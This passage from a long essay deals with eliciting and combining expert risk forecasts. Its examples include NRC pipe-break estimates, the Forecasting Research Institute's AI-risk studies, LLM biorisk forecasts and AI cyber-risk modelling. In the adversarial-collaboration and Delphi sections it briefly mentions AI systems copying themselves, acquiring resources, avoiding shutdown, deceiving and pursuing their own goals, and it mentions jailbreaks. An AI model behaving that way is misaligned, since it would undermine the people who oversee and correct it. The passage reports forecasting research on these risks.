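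The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of outside specialists that advises the NRC, reviewed a draft. In its letter, *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2004), the committee objected that the draft took geometric means of separate quantiles, whereas NUREG-1150 and the big earthquake studies had averaged whole distributions. It also objected that the analysts would not say which set of results was best. This put "an extraordinary burden on the users", who usually know little about combining expert judgments. The committee wanted the analysts to act like a SSHAC integrator and commit to one distribution that represented the expert community's knowledge.

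The final report added the averaged distributions but still recommended no single set of results for every purpose. NRC acknowledged the burden on users but replied that they could best judge which results suited their application. It defended the geometric mean by arguing that a group estimate should lie near the middle of the group, and that an arithmetic mean that depends on one or two people is not really a group estimate. It assumed that the panellists' errors were not systematically biased. It also argued that nobody on the panel had direct experience of events this rare, so their answers resembled guesses at almanac facts, for which the middle of a group's guesses is often surprisingly accurate. It cited a textbook by Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards, who generally recommend averaging probabilities but prefer averaging log-odds when the probabilities are very low.

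These are good reasons for describing the panel this way, but weaker ones for estimating the risk this way, because panellist C's high number came from a physical argument about how cracked pipes fail, and treating the number as random error assumes that the argument is wrong. The committee was also right about the quantiles. The geometric mean of the panellists' 95% quantiles is not the 95% quantile of any distribution that includes their disagreement, and a reader could easily mistake it for one.

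In practice, NRC staff looked at all the results. They started from conservative estimates at the limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, then considered operating experience, the layout of the pipes and the wish for stable rules, according to NRC's *Increased Enrichment of Conventional and Accident Tolerant Fuel Designs for Light-Water Reactors* (2025). The NRC dropped the rule in 2012 but later revived the idea in a proposed rule on more highly enriched fuel. By February 2026 it had merged that proposal into a general overhaul of reactor licensing (NRC, *Rulemaking Activities Planned*, 2026). It announced the overhaul on 1 July (NRC, 2026).

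### Reporting more than one number

An analyst can avoid much of this argument by showing each expert's answer, or each expert's whole curve if the question was about a quantity. A chart of the pipe-break results with one line per panellist would show C's line staying nearly flat while the others fell. If the chart also gave C's reasons, a regulator would know to inspect the recirculation pipes for corrosion, which an average could not have suggested. Harford describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast may have been accurate, but the planners had not asked whether people would use mainframes or laptops and game consoles.

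Another option is to report bounds. "Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10" accurately summarizes the five experts' answers, but the true probability could lie outside that range. Bounds derived from data (using the rule of three, for example) or from logic (such as the 10% and 11.1% for five routes to the same disaster) are more reliable because they don't depend on who was on the panel.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes separating evidence from ignorance. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you know that at least one side has a star, so your Belief in a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so its Plausibility is 4/6. Going by the sides you have seen, you might put the probability at 1/3. Lohn writes this as a triplet of 1/6 for the outcome, 2/6 against it and 3/6 for ignorance. Belief is the first number, Plausibility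 is one minus the second, and the probability is the first divided by the sum of the first two.

The expert who said 1 in 10 might have meant [0.1, 0.9, 0] or [0.001, 0.009, 0.99]. Both give a probability of 10%. In the first, the expert has strong evidence that the disaster probably won't happen. In the second, the expert has hardly any evidence either way, and the disaster has a Plausibility of 99.1%. To tell them apart, Lohn suggests that policymakers still ask for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the disaster will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Lohn thinks the answers could clarify disputes such as the 250-fold gap between groups of AI sceptics and AI-concerned forecasters.

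The questions are cheap and useful, but the arithmetic is less convincing. Dividing by the first two numbers is only one way to get a probability. Splitting the ignorance evenly gives 5/12 for the star instead of 1/3, and nearly 50% instead of 10% for the second triplet. Combining experts causes more trouble. Lohn takes two who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe and shows how the result depends on the treatment of the remaining 85% and 80%:

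| What the rest of each answer means | Combination rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Yager's rule counts conflict between the experts as ignorance, while Dempster's rule removes it and rescales what is left. In the second row, Dempster's rule is the same as starting at 50% and multiplying by each expert's odds, so it treats both answers as independent evidence against a catastrophe. Applied to the five experts, it would give about 1 in 890 trillion. For experts who have read the same material, Lohn instead recommends a version of logarithmic pooling. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce paradoxes and that people may judge Belief less accurately than probability because they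 have practised it less, but argues that the main aim is clearer communication.

### When the average changes the decision

Suppose the disaster would cost $100 million and a safety measure would certainly prevent it. The measure is worth buying if the probability of the disaster is higher than the measure's cost divided by $100 million.

| Cost of the measure | Probability needed to justify it | Experts who would buy it | Logarithmic pool or median | Linear pool |
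|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1 in 200,000 | 5 | Buy | Buy |
| $50,000 | 0.05% | 3 | Buy | Buy |
| $500,000 | 0.5% | 2 | Don't buy | Buy |
| $5 million | 5% | 1 | Don't buy | Don't buy |
| $20 million | 20% | 0 | Don't buy | Don't buy |

If the measure costs $500 or $20 million, the experts' disagreement doesn't affect the decision. At $50,000 or $5 million, the experts disagree about what to do, but every average leads to the same decision. The choice of average matters only if the measure costs between about $100,000 and $2.2 million. An analyst who calculates this range before combining the estimates may find that the costs of the decision-maker's options all fall outside it. If one falls inside, a cheaper measure that removes most of the risk, or a study of whether the most alarmed expert is right, may be better than choosing an average.

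Some regulators compare a high quantile, rather than the mean, with a limit. ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) describes draft guidance in the NRC's 2026 overhaul, which sorts events that can start an accident by the upper 95% bound on their frequency. If that bound is 100 or more per million years, a conservative analysis must show that the plant's safety systems can handle the event. Between 1 and 100, a more realistic analysis is enough. Below 1, the event usually needs no analysis.

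Using a bound makes the rule more cautious, but analysts still have to combine the experts' answers to get that bound. The following example applies these limits to NUREG-1829's 95% quantiles. It is only an illustration, since existing rules require plants to analyse large pipe breaks however rare they are.

| Break | Geometric mean | Average of whole distributions | Change in required analysis |
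|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling-water, 7 inches | 29 | 650 | Realistic to conservative |
| Pressurized-water, 3 inches | 61 | 280 | Realistic to conservative |
| Pressurized-water, 14 inches | 0.58 | 5.7 | None to realistic |
| Pressurized-water, 31 inches | 0.081 | 2.5 | None to realistic |

For the other eight combinations of reactor and break size, all three ways of averaging lead to the same requirement, even where their results differ by a factor of ten.

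## Finding out why experts disagree

When one expert's estimate is far above the others, an analyst can look for evidence that would settle who is right, but first has to find out what the disagreement is about. Suppose three engineers estimate the chance that a dam will burst within ten years. Anna says about 1%, and Ben and Carla both say about 0.2%. All three think the risk depends on whether the dam's drains are blocked, so the analyst asks them how likely that is. The analyst also asks for two conditional forecasts, which are probabilities given on the assumption that some other event does or does not happen:

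| | Drains are blocked | Dam bursts if they are blocked | Dam bursts if they are clear | Dam bursts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 2% | 0.1% | 1.05% |
| Ben | 5% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.195% |
| Carla | 50% | 0.29% | 0.1% | 0.195% |

The last column follows from the other three. If U is the burst and C is the drains being blocked, then

P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U if not C)

For Anna this is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 0.1%, or 1.05%.

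Ben and Carla give the same final answer for different reasons. Ben disagrees with Anna only about the state of the drains, so they would agree after an inspection, whatever it found. Carla disagrees with Anna about what blocked drains do to a dam. If an inspector found the drains blocked, the gap between Anna and Carla would double, from 0.86 to 1.71 percentage points. To settle their disagreement, they need a study of how water pressure builds up inside dams.

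The state of the drains is a crux for Anna and Ben, meaning they expect that learning it would change their probability for a larger question. It is a much weaker crux for Carla.

Conditional forecasts also let an analyst check whether an expert's numbers are coherent. Suppose a fourth engineer gives the dam a 1% chance of bursting, the drains a 20% chance of being blocked, and the dam a 10% chance of bursting if the drains are blocked. The chance that the drains are blocked and the dam bursts is then 20% × 10%, or 2%. That can't be higher than the overall chance of a burst, which the engineer put at 1%, so at least one of the three numbers has to change.

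The same arithmetic limits how much anyone can expect to revise an estimate. An engineer who puts the risk at 0.1% can't also believe there is more than a 10% chance that new evidence will raise her estimate to 1%, because 10% × 1% is already 0.1%.

A conditional forecast is not a claim about causes. An engineer may think a dam is more likely to burst if its owner calls in emergency consultants, because the call suggests that the dam is already in trouble.

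### Specialists and superforecasters

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters had from June to October 2022 to persuade each other. The 169 forecasters worked in four stages. They worked first alone, then in teams made up only of specialists or only of superforecasters, and then in mixed teams formed by merging these. In the last stage, each team saw another team's work. Participants could also earn money by writing persuasive reasons.

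| Median probability by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. It also found that participants who gave high estimates for AI risk tended to give high estimates for nuclear and biological risks. Disagreement between the groups over facts specific to AI would not obviously explain this pattern by itself.

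But the tournament may have been a poor test of persuasion. In comments on the institute's announcement, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the original reasoning. Another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. According to a third commenter, 51% of the specialists and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out.

### Eight weeks of argument

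The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer participants, in much closer contact. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the study in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify evidence that would change their minds.

The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Because the organisers chose people for their disagreement, the gap between the groups doesn't show how far specialists in general disagree.

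The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants answered most of these in about ten minutes each, but spent about an hour on each of four questions.

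| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The ratio of the two medians fell from 250 to about 170, but not all of the drop came from argument. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed the change to the policy response to AI risk, which grew that spring after OpenAI released GPT-4.

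Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the remaining gap:

| Possible explanation | Their conclusion |
|---|---|
| The groups had not engaged with or understood each other's arguments | Moderate evidence against |
| They expected different developments by 2030 | Explains little of the gap |
| They expected different developments in the long run | Substantial evidence for |
| They had deeper disagreements that went beyond AI | Often seemed to be the case |

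The evidence on whether the groups understood each other comes mainly from a survey in which participants listed the best arguments on both sides. Each group described the other's case much as the other group did. Both, for example, listed among the sceptics' arguments that a long chain of things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and that killing everyone is hard. But one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case left out the first argument on that group's own list, which was that *survival* would require many things to go right. That argument directly answers the sceptics' point about long chains.

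The groups agreed more about the long run than about this century. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). They also gave similar probabilities that AI would do severe harm at some point in the next thousand years, by causing extinction, halving the population or making human life miserable. But they expected the harm at different times:

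| When AI first does severe harm | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

These are medians, so the columns need not add up to 100%. The two groups' median dates for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future were 2450 and 2045. Their agreement about the next thousand years is therefore of little help to a government deciding what to do this decade.

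Rosenberg and colleagues also say the groups differed in what they counted as good evidence. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of others. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humanity would survive alongside something smarter than itself.

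Readers of the summary doubted that this amounted to a difference in worldview. One pointed out that the concerned group might trust long theoretical arguments only about AI, perhaps making an exception for an idea they were attached to. Another thought the difference came from the positions themselves, because someone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory of why it will happen, while someone who doesn't can point to history. To test these explanations, researchers would need to see how the same people argue about other subjects, which the study did not do.

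### A question that closes 5% of the gap

Most of the proposed cruxes had answers due by 2030. One of the strongest asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much the answer would reduce the disagreement in each of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. This is the pair with the median result, under the aliases the researchers gave them:

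| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake put the chance of a yes at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%. The researchers used a compromise of 22%, based on the geometric mean of the two forecasters' odds. The gap between the two would be 30.3 points after a yes and 19.2 points after a no, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, which is 1 point less than today. On the researchers' preferred logarithmic measure, the reduction is 5.35%.

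If the answer was yes, the gap between Yael's and Blake's estimates would grow in percentage points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake barely more. The gap would shrink only if the answer was no, and only because Yael would become less worried.

Even the 1-point reduction depends on the compromise. By Yael's own probabilities, the expected gap after the answer is still 22.7 points, because a coherent forecaster who expected to be less worried tomorrow should already be less worried today. By Blake's 15%, it is 20.9 points. So we should expect the question to bring them closer only to the extent that Yael overestimates the chance of a yes.

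Other questions would have widened the disagreement. One was whether, by 2030, at least three of five named researchers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, would say they had halved their own estimates. A yes would lower the concerned group's median from 25% to 6% and leave the median sceptic's estimate unchanged. But a no was more likely, and it would make the concerned participants more worried, moving them further from the sceptics.

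Participants could also disagree about whether an event would be good or bad news. Ten thought that world economic growth above 15% in any year up to 2070 would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was coming.

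### Measuring what a question is worth

The value of information is the change in belief that someone expects from learning the answer to a question. It depends on how likely each answer is and how far it would move the forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues measure it with relative entropy, which the Classical Model also uses to score calibration:

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + (1 − P(C)) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

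D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Here p is the old probability, q is the new one, and D is zero when the two are equal. The result is the improvement the forecaster expects in her logarithmic score on the main question. The researchers chose a logarithmic measure because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

Take a forecaster who gives a catastrophe a 20% chance and a crux a 35% chance of coming true. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. Then

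- D(28%, 20%) is 0.0184
- D(15.7%, 20%) is 0.0062
- the value of information is 0.35 × 0.0184 + 0.65 × 0.0062, or 0.0104.

The researchers interpret this number by dividing it by the value of an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who puts the probability at 20%, the oracle is worth −0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.8 ln 0.8, or 0.50, so the crux is worth about 2% of perfect knowledge. That is close to the highest share for any question resolving by 2030 for the median concerned participant. The division also makes sceptics and concerned participants easier to compare, because an oracle is worth about 70 times as much to someone at 25% as to someone at 0.1%, who is already nearly sure of the answer.

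For each group, the most valuable question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, this was the question about the five alignment researchers, which was worth 2.4% as much as perfect knowledge. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more, which was worth 1.2% as much. Some questions on popular topics were worth nothing to the median member of either group, including whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release.

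A question with a low value of information can still be useful to a government choosing which warning signs to watch for. For example, the sceptics' median would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the first with at least 10,000 deaths or $1 billion in damage and the second ten times as large. They gave this only about a 0.25% chance of happening, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the answer.

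The calculation depends on the conditional forecasts, which were shaky. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on the escalating disasters, their median forecast of a catastrophe given those disasters was 37%. When they spent an hour on a more detailed version, it was 17%, below their starting forecast. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. People may also be bad at predicting their own reactions. Concerned participants often expected new policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet some lowered their forecasts during the study because policymakers had begun to pay attention.

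### Conditional trees

Participants may have failed to think of the best cruxes. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried a more systematic way to find them. A conditional tree shows how a forecast for a distant outcome would change depending on whether earlier events happen. It resembles an event tree, but its events only have to be informative about the outcome and need not be steps towards it.

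The researchers interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person to name an event that was at least 10% likely by a certain year, often 2030, and would greatly raise their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI. They then asked for a further event by a later year, assuming the earlier one had happened. A separate team turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions.

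Eight superforecasters, all sceptics from the adversarial collaboration, spent about a minute forecasting each question. The researchers used these forecasts, along with guesses about what concerned experts would say, to choose a shorter list of questions for more careful study. For comparison, they took ten of the most popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

| Question | Average share of perfect knowledge |
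|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response? | 6.34% |
| Will AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money? | 3.55% |
| Best of the popular questions: will researchers solve the alignment of superintelligent AI? | 0.28% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among those resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

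The comparison favoured the new method because McCaslin and colleagues had selected most of the interview questions partly for their high value of information, while the popular questions came from sites that don't aim for it. The averages also rest on seven or eight people, so one person's answers can change them substantially. The question about voting and travel got much of its score from one enthusiastic respondent, and every question had at least one respondent who would learn little or nothing from it.

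The ratings by concerned experts are even weaker evidence, because only four to six people answered each question. The first round of selection did not predict their views well. For example, a question about AI systems making purchases on their own, which the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half of the list, came second among the experts' choices for 2030.

A full tree also needs to show how the questions interact. If two events usually happen together, learning about the second adds little once the first is known. The researchers therefore asked the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of yes and no answers to four of the best questions. Ten questions would have produced 1,024 combinations, so a tree that people fill in by hand has to stay small.

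### AI and epidemics

Conditional forecasts are easier to use when the event is closer and a government or company can test or change the conditions. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The main question was how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose.

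| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their most advanced models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around safety rules. Companies that make synthetic DNA would have to screen customers and orders. By these medians, the safeguards would remove about 90% of the risk that the AI capability added. A policymaker can act on this estimate even if the baseline of 0.3% is wrong.

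Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

The risk did not necessarily rise to 1.5%. An expert who says 0.3% overall and 1.5% if the capability arrives can give its arrival at most a 20% chance under the coherence rule. Such an expert may have been imagining a world in which AI was advancing surprisingly fast in every respect. If AI passes the test but is less useful in a real laboratory than the expert assumed, 1.5% is too high.

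A later trial measured usefulness in the laboratory directly. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe how the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It assigned them at random to use the internet alone or the internet and language models from mid-2025. Beforehand, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many would complete all three core tasks:

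| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Whole panel's median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant. Forecasters had underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and then overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory.

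Sixty-five forecasters answered again after seeing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of estimates also narrowed considerably, but the forecasters had seen one another's predictions as well as the result, so some of the agreement may be imitation.

The second panel's earlier median of 0.3% suggests that the first panel's conditional forecasts were a poor guide. Active Site approached the institute about the survey in August 2025, months after o3 had matched the virologists, so by those forecasts the second panel should have started much closer to 1.5%. The second panel had different members, but it also used a broader definition of an outbreak, which should have made its estimate higher.

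Parry and colleagues also asked what the forecasters would believe if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of novices with AI succeeded, against 5% without it, their median estimate of the risk for 2028 would be 0.7%. The forecasters expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Repeating the trial would test those predictions and show whether the forecasters responded to the result as they had said they would.

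## Expert panels and AI panels on the risks of AI

In late 2025, a panel of 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk from AI, from discrimination and loss of privacy to cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue their own goals. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's average probability of a catastrophe within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. In May and June 2026, another expert panel gave a median probability of 0.3% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2030. Much of the gap comes from the panels' different definitions of a catastrophe.

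### A Delphi study of 24 risks

The 272 experts qualified through at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications, and each rated only the risks they said they knew about. The number of raters per risk therefore ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions people cannot explain.

For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the next five years. The full scale covers ten kinds of harm, including these three:

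| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | None | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

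The experts did this twice, first assuming "business as usual", in which companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. They then assumed "pragmatic mitigations", cost-effective measures that the researchers deliberately left vague.

In the first round, in September 2025, the experts answered alone. In the October and November rounds, they saw charts of the panel's earlier answers and anonymous comments, and could revise their own answers. On the risk that AI systems pursue goals in conflict with human ones, for example, they could read an AI-written summary and a dozen comments in full. Some commenters expected serious harm by 2030, while others denied that AI has goals at all. The survey form filled in each person's previous answers, which saved time but made it easier to keep an answer than to reconsider it. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The main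 results are final averages, which do not show how much the feedback changed anyone's answers.

| Average probability of catastrophe by 2030 | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-proliferation, whether through misuse, an accident or the AI system's own goals. With mitigations, environmental harm and inequality also stayed above 10%, and no risk fell below 5%. Several of the highest-rated risks fell the most, but as Saeri and colleagues point out, they had the most room to fall, so this doesn't show that they are the easiest to reduce.

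The study did not elicit the probability that at least one of the 24 risks leads to a catastrophe. That probability can't be lower than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. But the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon could count under both of the first two rows.

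MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public summary, concludes that most established risk-management frameworks, such as American dam-safety guidelines, would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. However, a dam failure is much better defined than the top level of this scale, which an expert could choose with a million deaths, an expensive recession or a surveillance state in mind.

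### A million deaths and a tenth of humanity

The 0.3% comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth survey, which defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population (over 800 million people) within five years.

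Experts in the same survey also estimated the chance of a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median estimates were a 62% chance that this happens by 2050 and, if it happens, a 25% chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031, though a product of medians is only a rough guide.

| Panel | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
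| Delphi study | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities alone | 21.5% by 2030 |
| LEAP experts | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion, from any AI-driven event | About 16% by 2031 |
| LEAP experts | Over a tenth of humanity dead, from any AI-related catastrophe | 0.3% by 2030 |

LEAP's experts thus considered the smaller event about 50 times as likely as the larger one, while 21.5% is about 70 times 0.3%. The smaller LEAP event is easier to reach than the Delphi study's top level, because 50 deaths are enough. The thresholds for deaths and money can therefore explain a factor of at most 50, and other differences must account for the remaining factor of at least 1.4.

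Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity, which may help explain why the size of the event matters so much. The forecasts also depend on the speed of AI progress. The median expert's estimate of 0.3% falls to 0.08% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and rises to 1% if AI by then can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work.

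The thresholds also imply very different ratios of money to lives. The Delphi study's top level equates a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. LEAP's smaller event equates 50 deaths with $100 billion, or $2 billion per death. Most disasters would probably reach the Delphi threshold through financial losses long before deaths, and the reverse is true of LEAP's.

The Delphi experts also rated total harm over five years, which need not come from one event. One of them wrote that it would be hard to keep the cost of discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year with practical measures. At that rate, discrimination would reach the catastrophic level of $100 billion in five years without anything that most people would call a disaster. Fraud could reach that level too. Americans reported losing nearly $21 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025, which would add up to more than $100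 billion over five years, though AI would be responsible for only part of it.

The choice of panelists may explain some of the gap. The Delphi study recruited specialists in AI risk, some of whom nominated themselves, and asked them only about their own specialities, which may be the risks that worry them most. On LEAP's smaller event, at least, superforecasters differed little from experts, giving it a 70% chance by 2050. Members of the public gave it 35%.

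The answer format could also have raised the Delphi figures. Zihlmann found that people's answers drift towards an equal share for each category, which is 20% on a scale with five levels. By his formula, an expert who believes a catastrophe has a 1% chance but gives half the weight to the equal share will report 10.5%. Nobody has tested whether this happened here. The drift can't fully explain the figures, because the panel's answers differed between risks and fell when the experts assumed mitigations.

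The Delphi figures are also means, which a few high answers can raise, whereas LEAP's are medians. Saeri and colleagues say their experts differed sharply over how probable the catastrophic level was, so the Delphi medians may be well below the means.

The definitions are probably the largest cause of the gap, but format and averaging could each have changed the result several-fold. To separate these causes, researchers would have to ask the same experts both questions in the same format. Until someone does, the 10% figure for 18 risks is better evidence of which risks worry specialists than of how likely a mass-casualty disaster is.

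### From test scores to expected losses

Both panels judged whole catastrophes. Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI have instead asked experts to estimate one factor in a cyberattack at a time, given what an AI system can do in tests. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that combine a type of attacker, a target and a method.
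2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these factors for a world where attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose a test of AI ability that is relevant to each factor.
5. Ask experts how the factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve test tasks of a given difficulty.
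6. Combine the answers in a simulation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten criminal gangs each attack 20 companies a year. Their phishing emails get them in 10% of the time, their malware then works 25% of the time, and after that they achieve their aim 40% of the time. That makes two successful attacks a year on average. If each does $5 million in damage, the expected annual loss is $10 million. If AI raises only the malware's chance of success, from 25% to 35%, the expected annual loss rises to $14 million.

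In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried the fifth step on the malware stage of such an attack. They used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles that lists the fastest human team's time on each. They picked five puzzles with times between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each one, they asked cybersecurity experts to suppose it was the hardest puzzle an AI system could solve, and to estimate the chance that criminals using that system would succeed with their malware. The experts knew the estimated chance without AI, 25%, which came from professional forecasters in another study.

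The study followed the IDEA protocol at high speed. For each puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and answer privately, five minutes to discuss, and two and a half minutes to answer again. Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and seven answered for every puzzle. The researchers then excluded two who had misunderstood the question.

By these estimates, the AI models of early 2025 raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. A model that could solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The wide range reflects a split between two groups that held their discussions separately. Here are their answers for a puzzle that took the fastest human team about four hours:

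| | Private first answers | Answers after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| Group B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

The answers within each group moved closer together, but the gap between the two averages grew from 18 percentage points to 25. Group A argued that many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI system that can solve hard problems would help them greatly. Group B argued that real malware development is much messier than a puzzle. One member of Group B could not have solved the puzzle in four hours, but still thought AI would help only a little, because building tools around a language model is hard.

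Splitting a panel is an easy way to find out how much the result depends on who speaks first. If the researchers had put all five experts in one group, the final answers might have agreed closely, and nobody would have known the size of this effect. The split also identified how well success at puzzles predicts success in a real attack as a crux, which more puzzles cannot resolve. Murray and colleagues recommend studies that measure this directly by comparing people who have AI with people who do not, as Active Site's trial did for laboratory work.

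### The simulation

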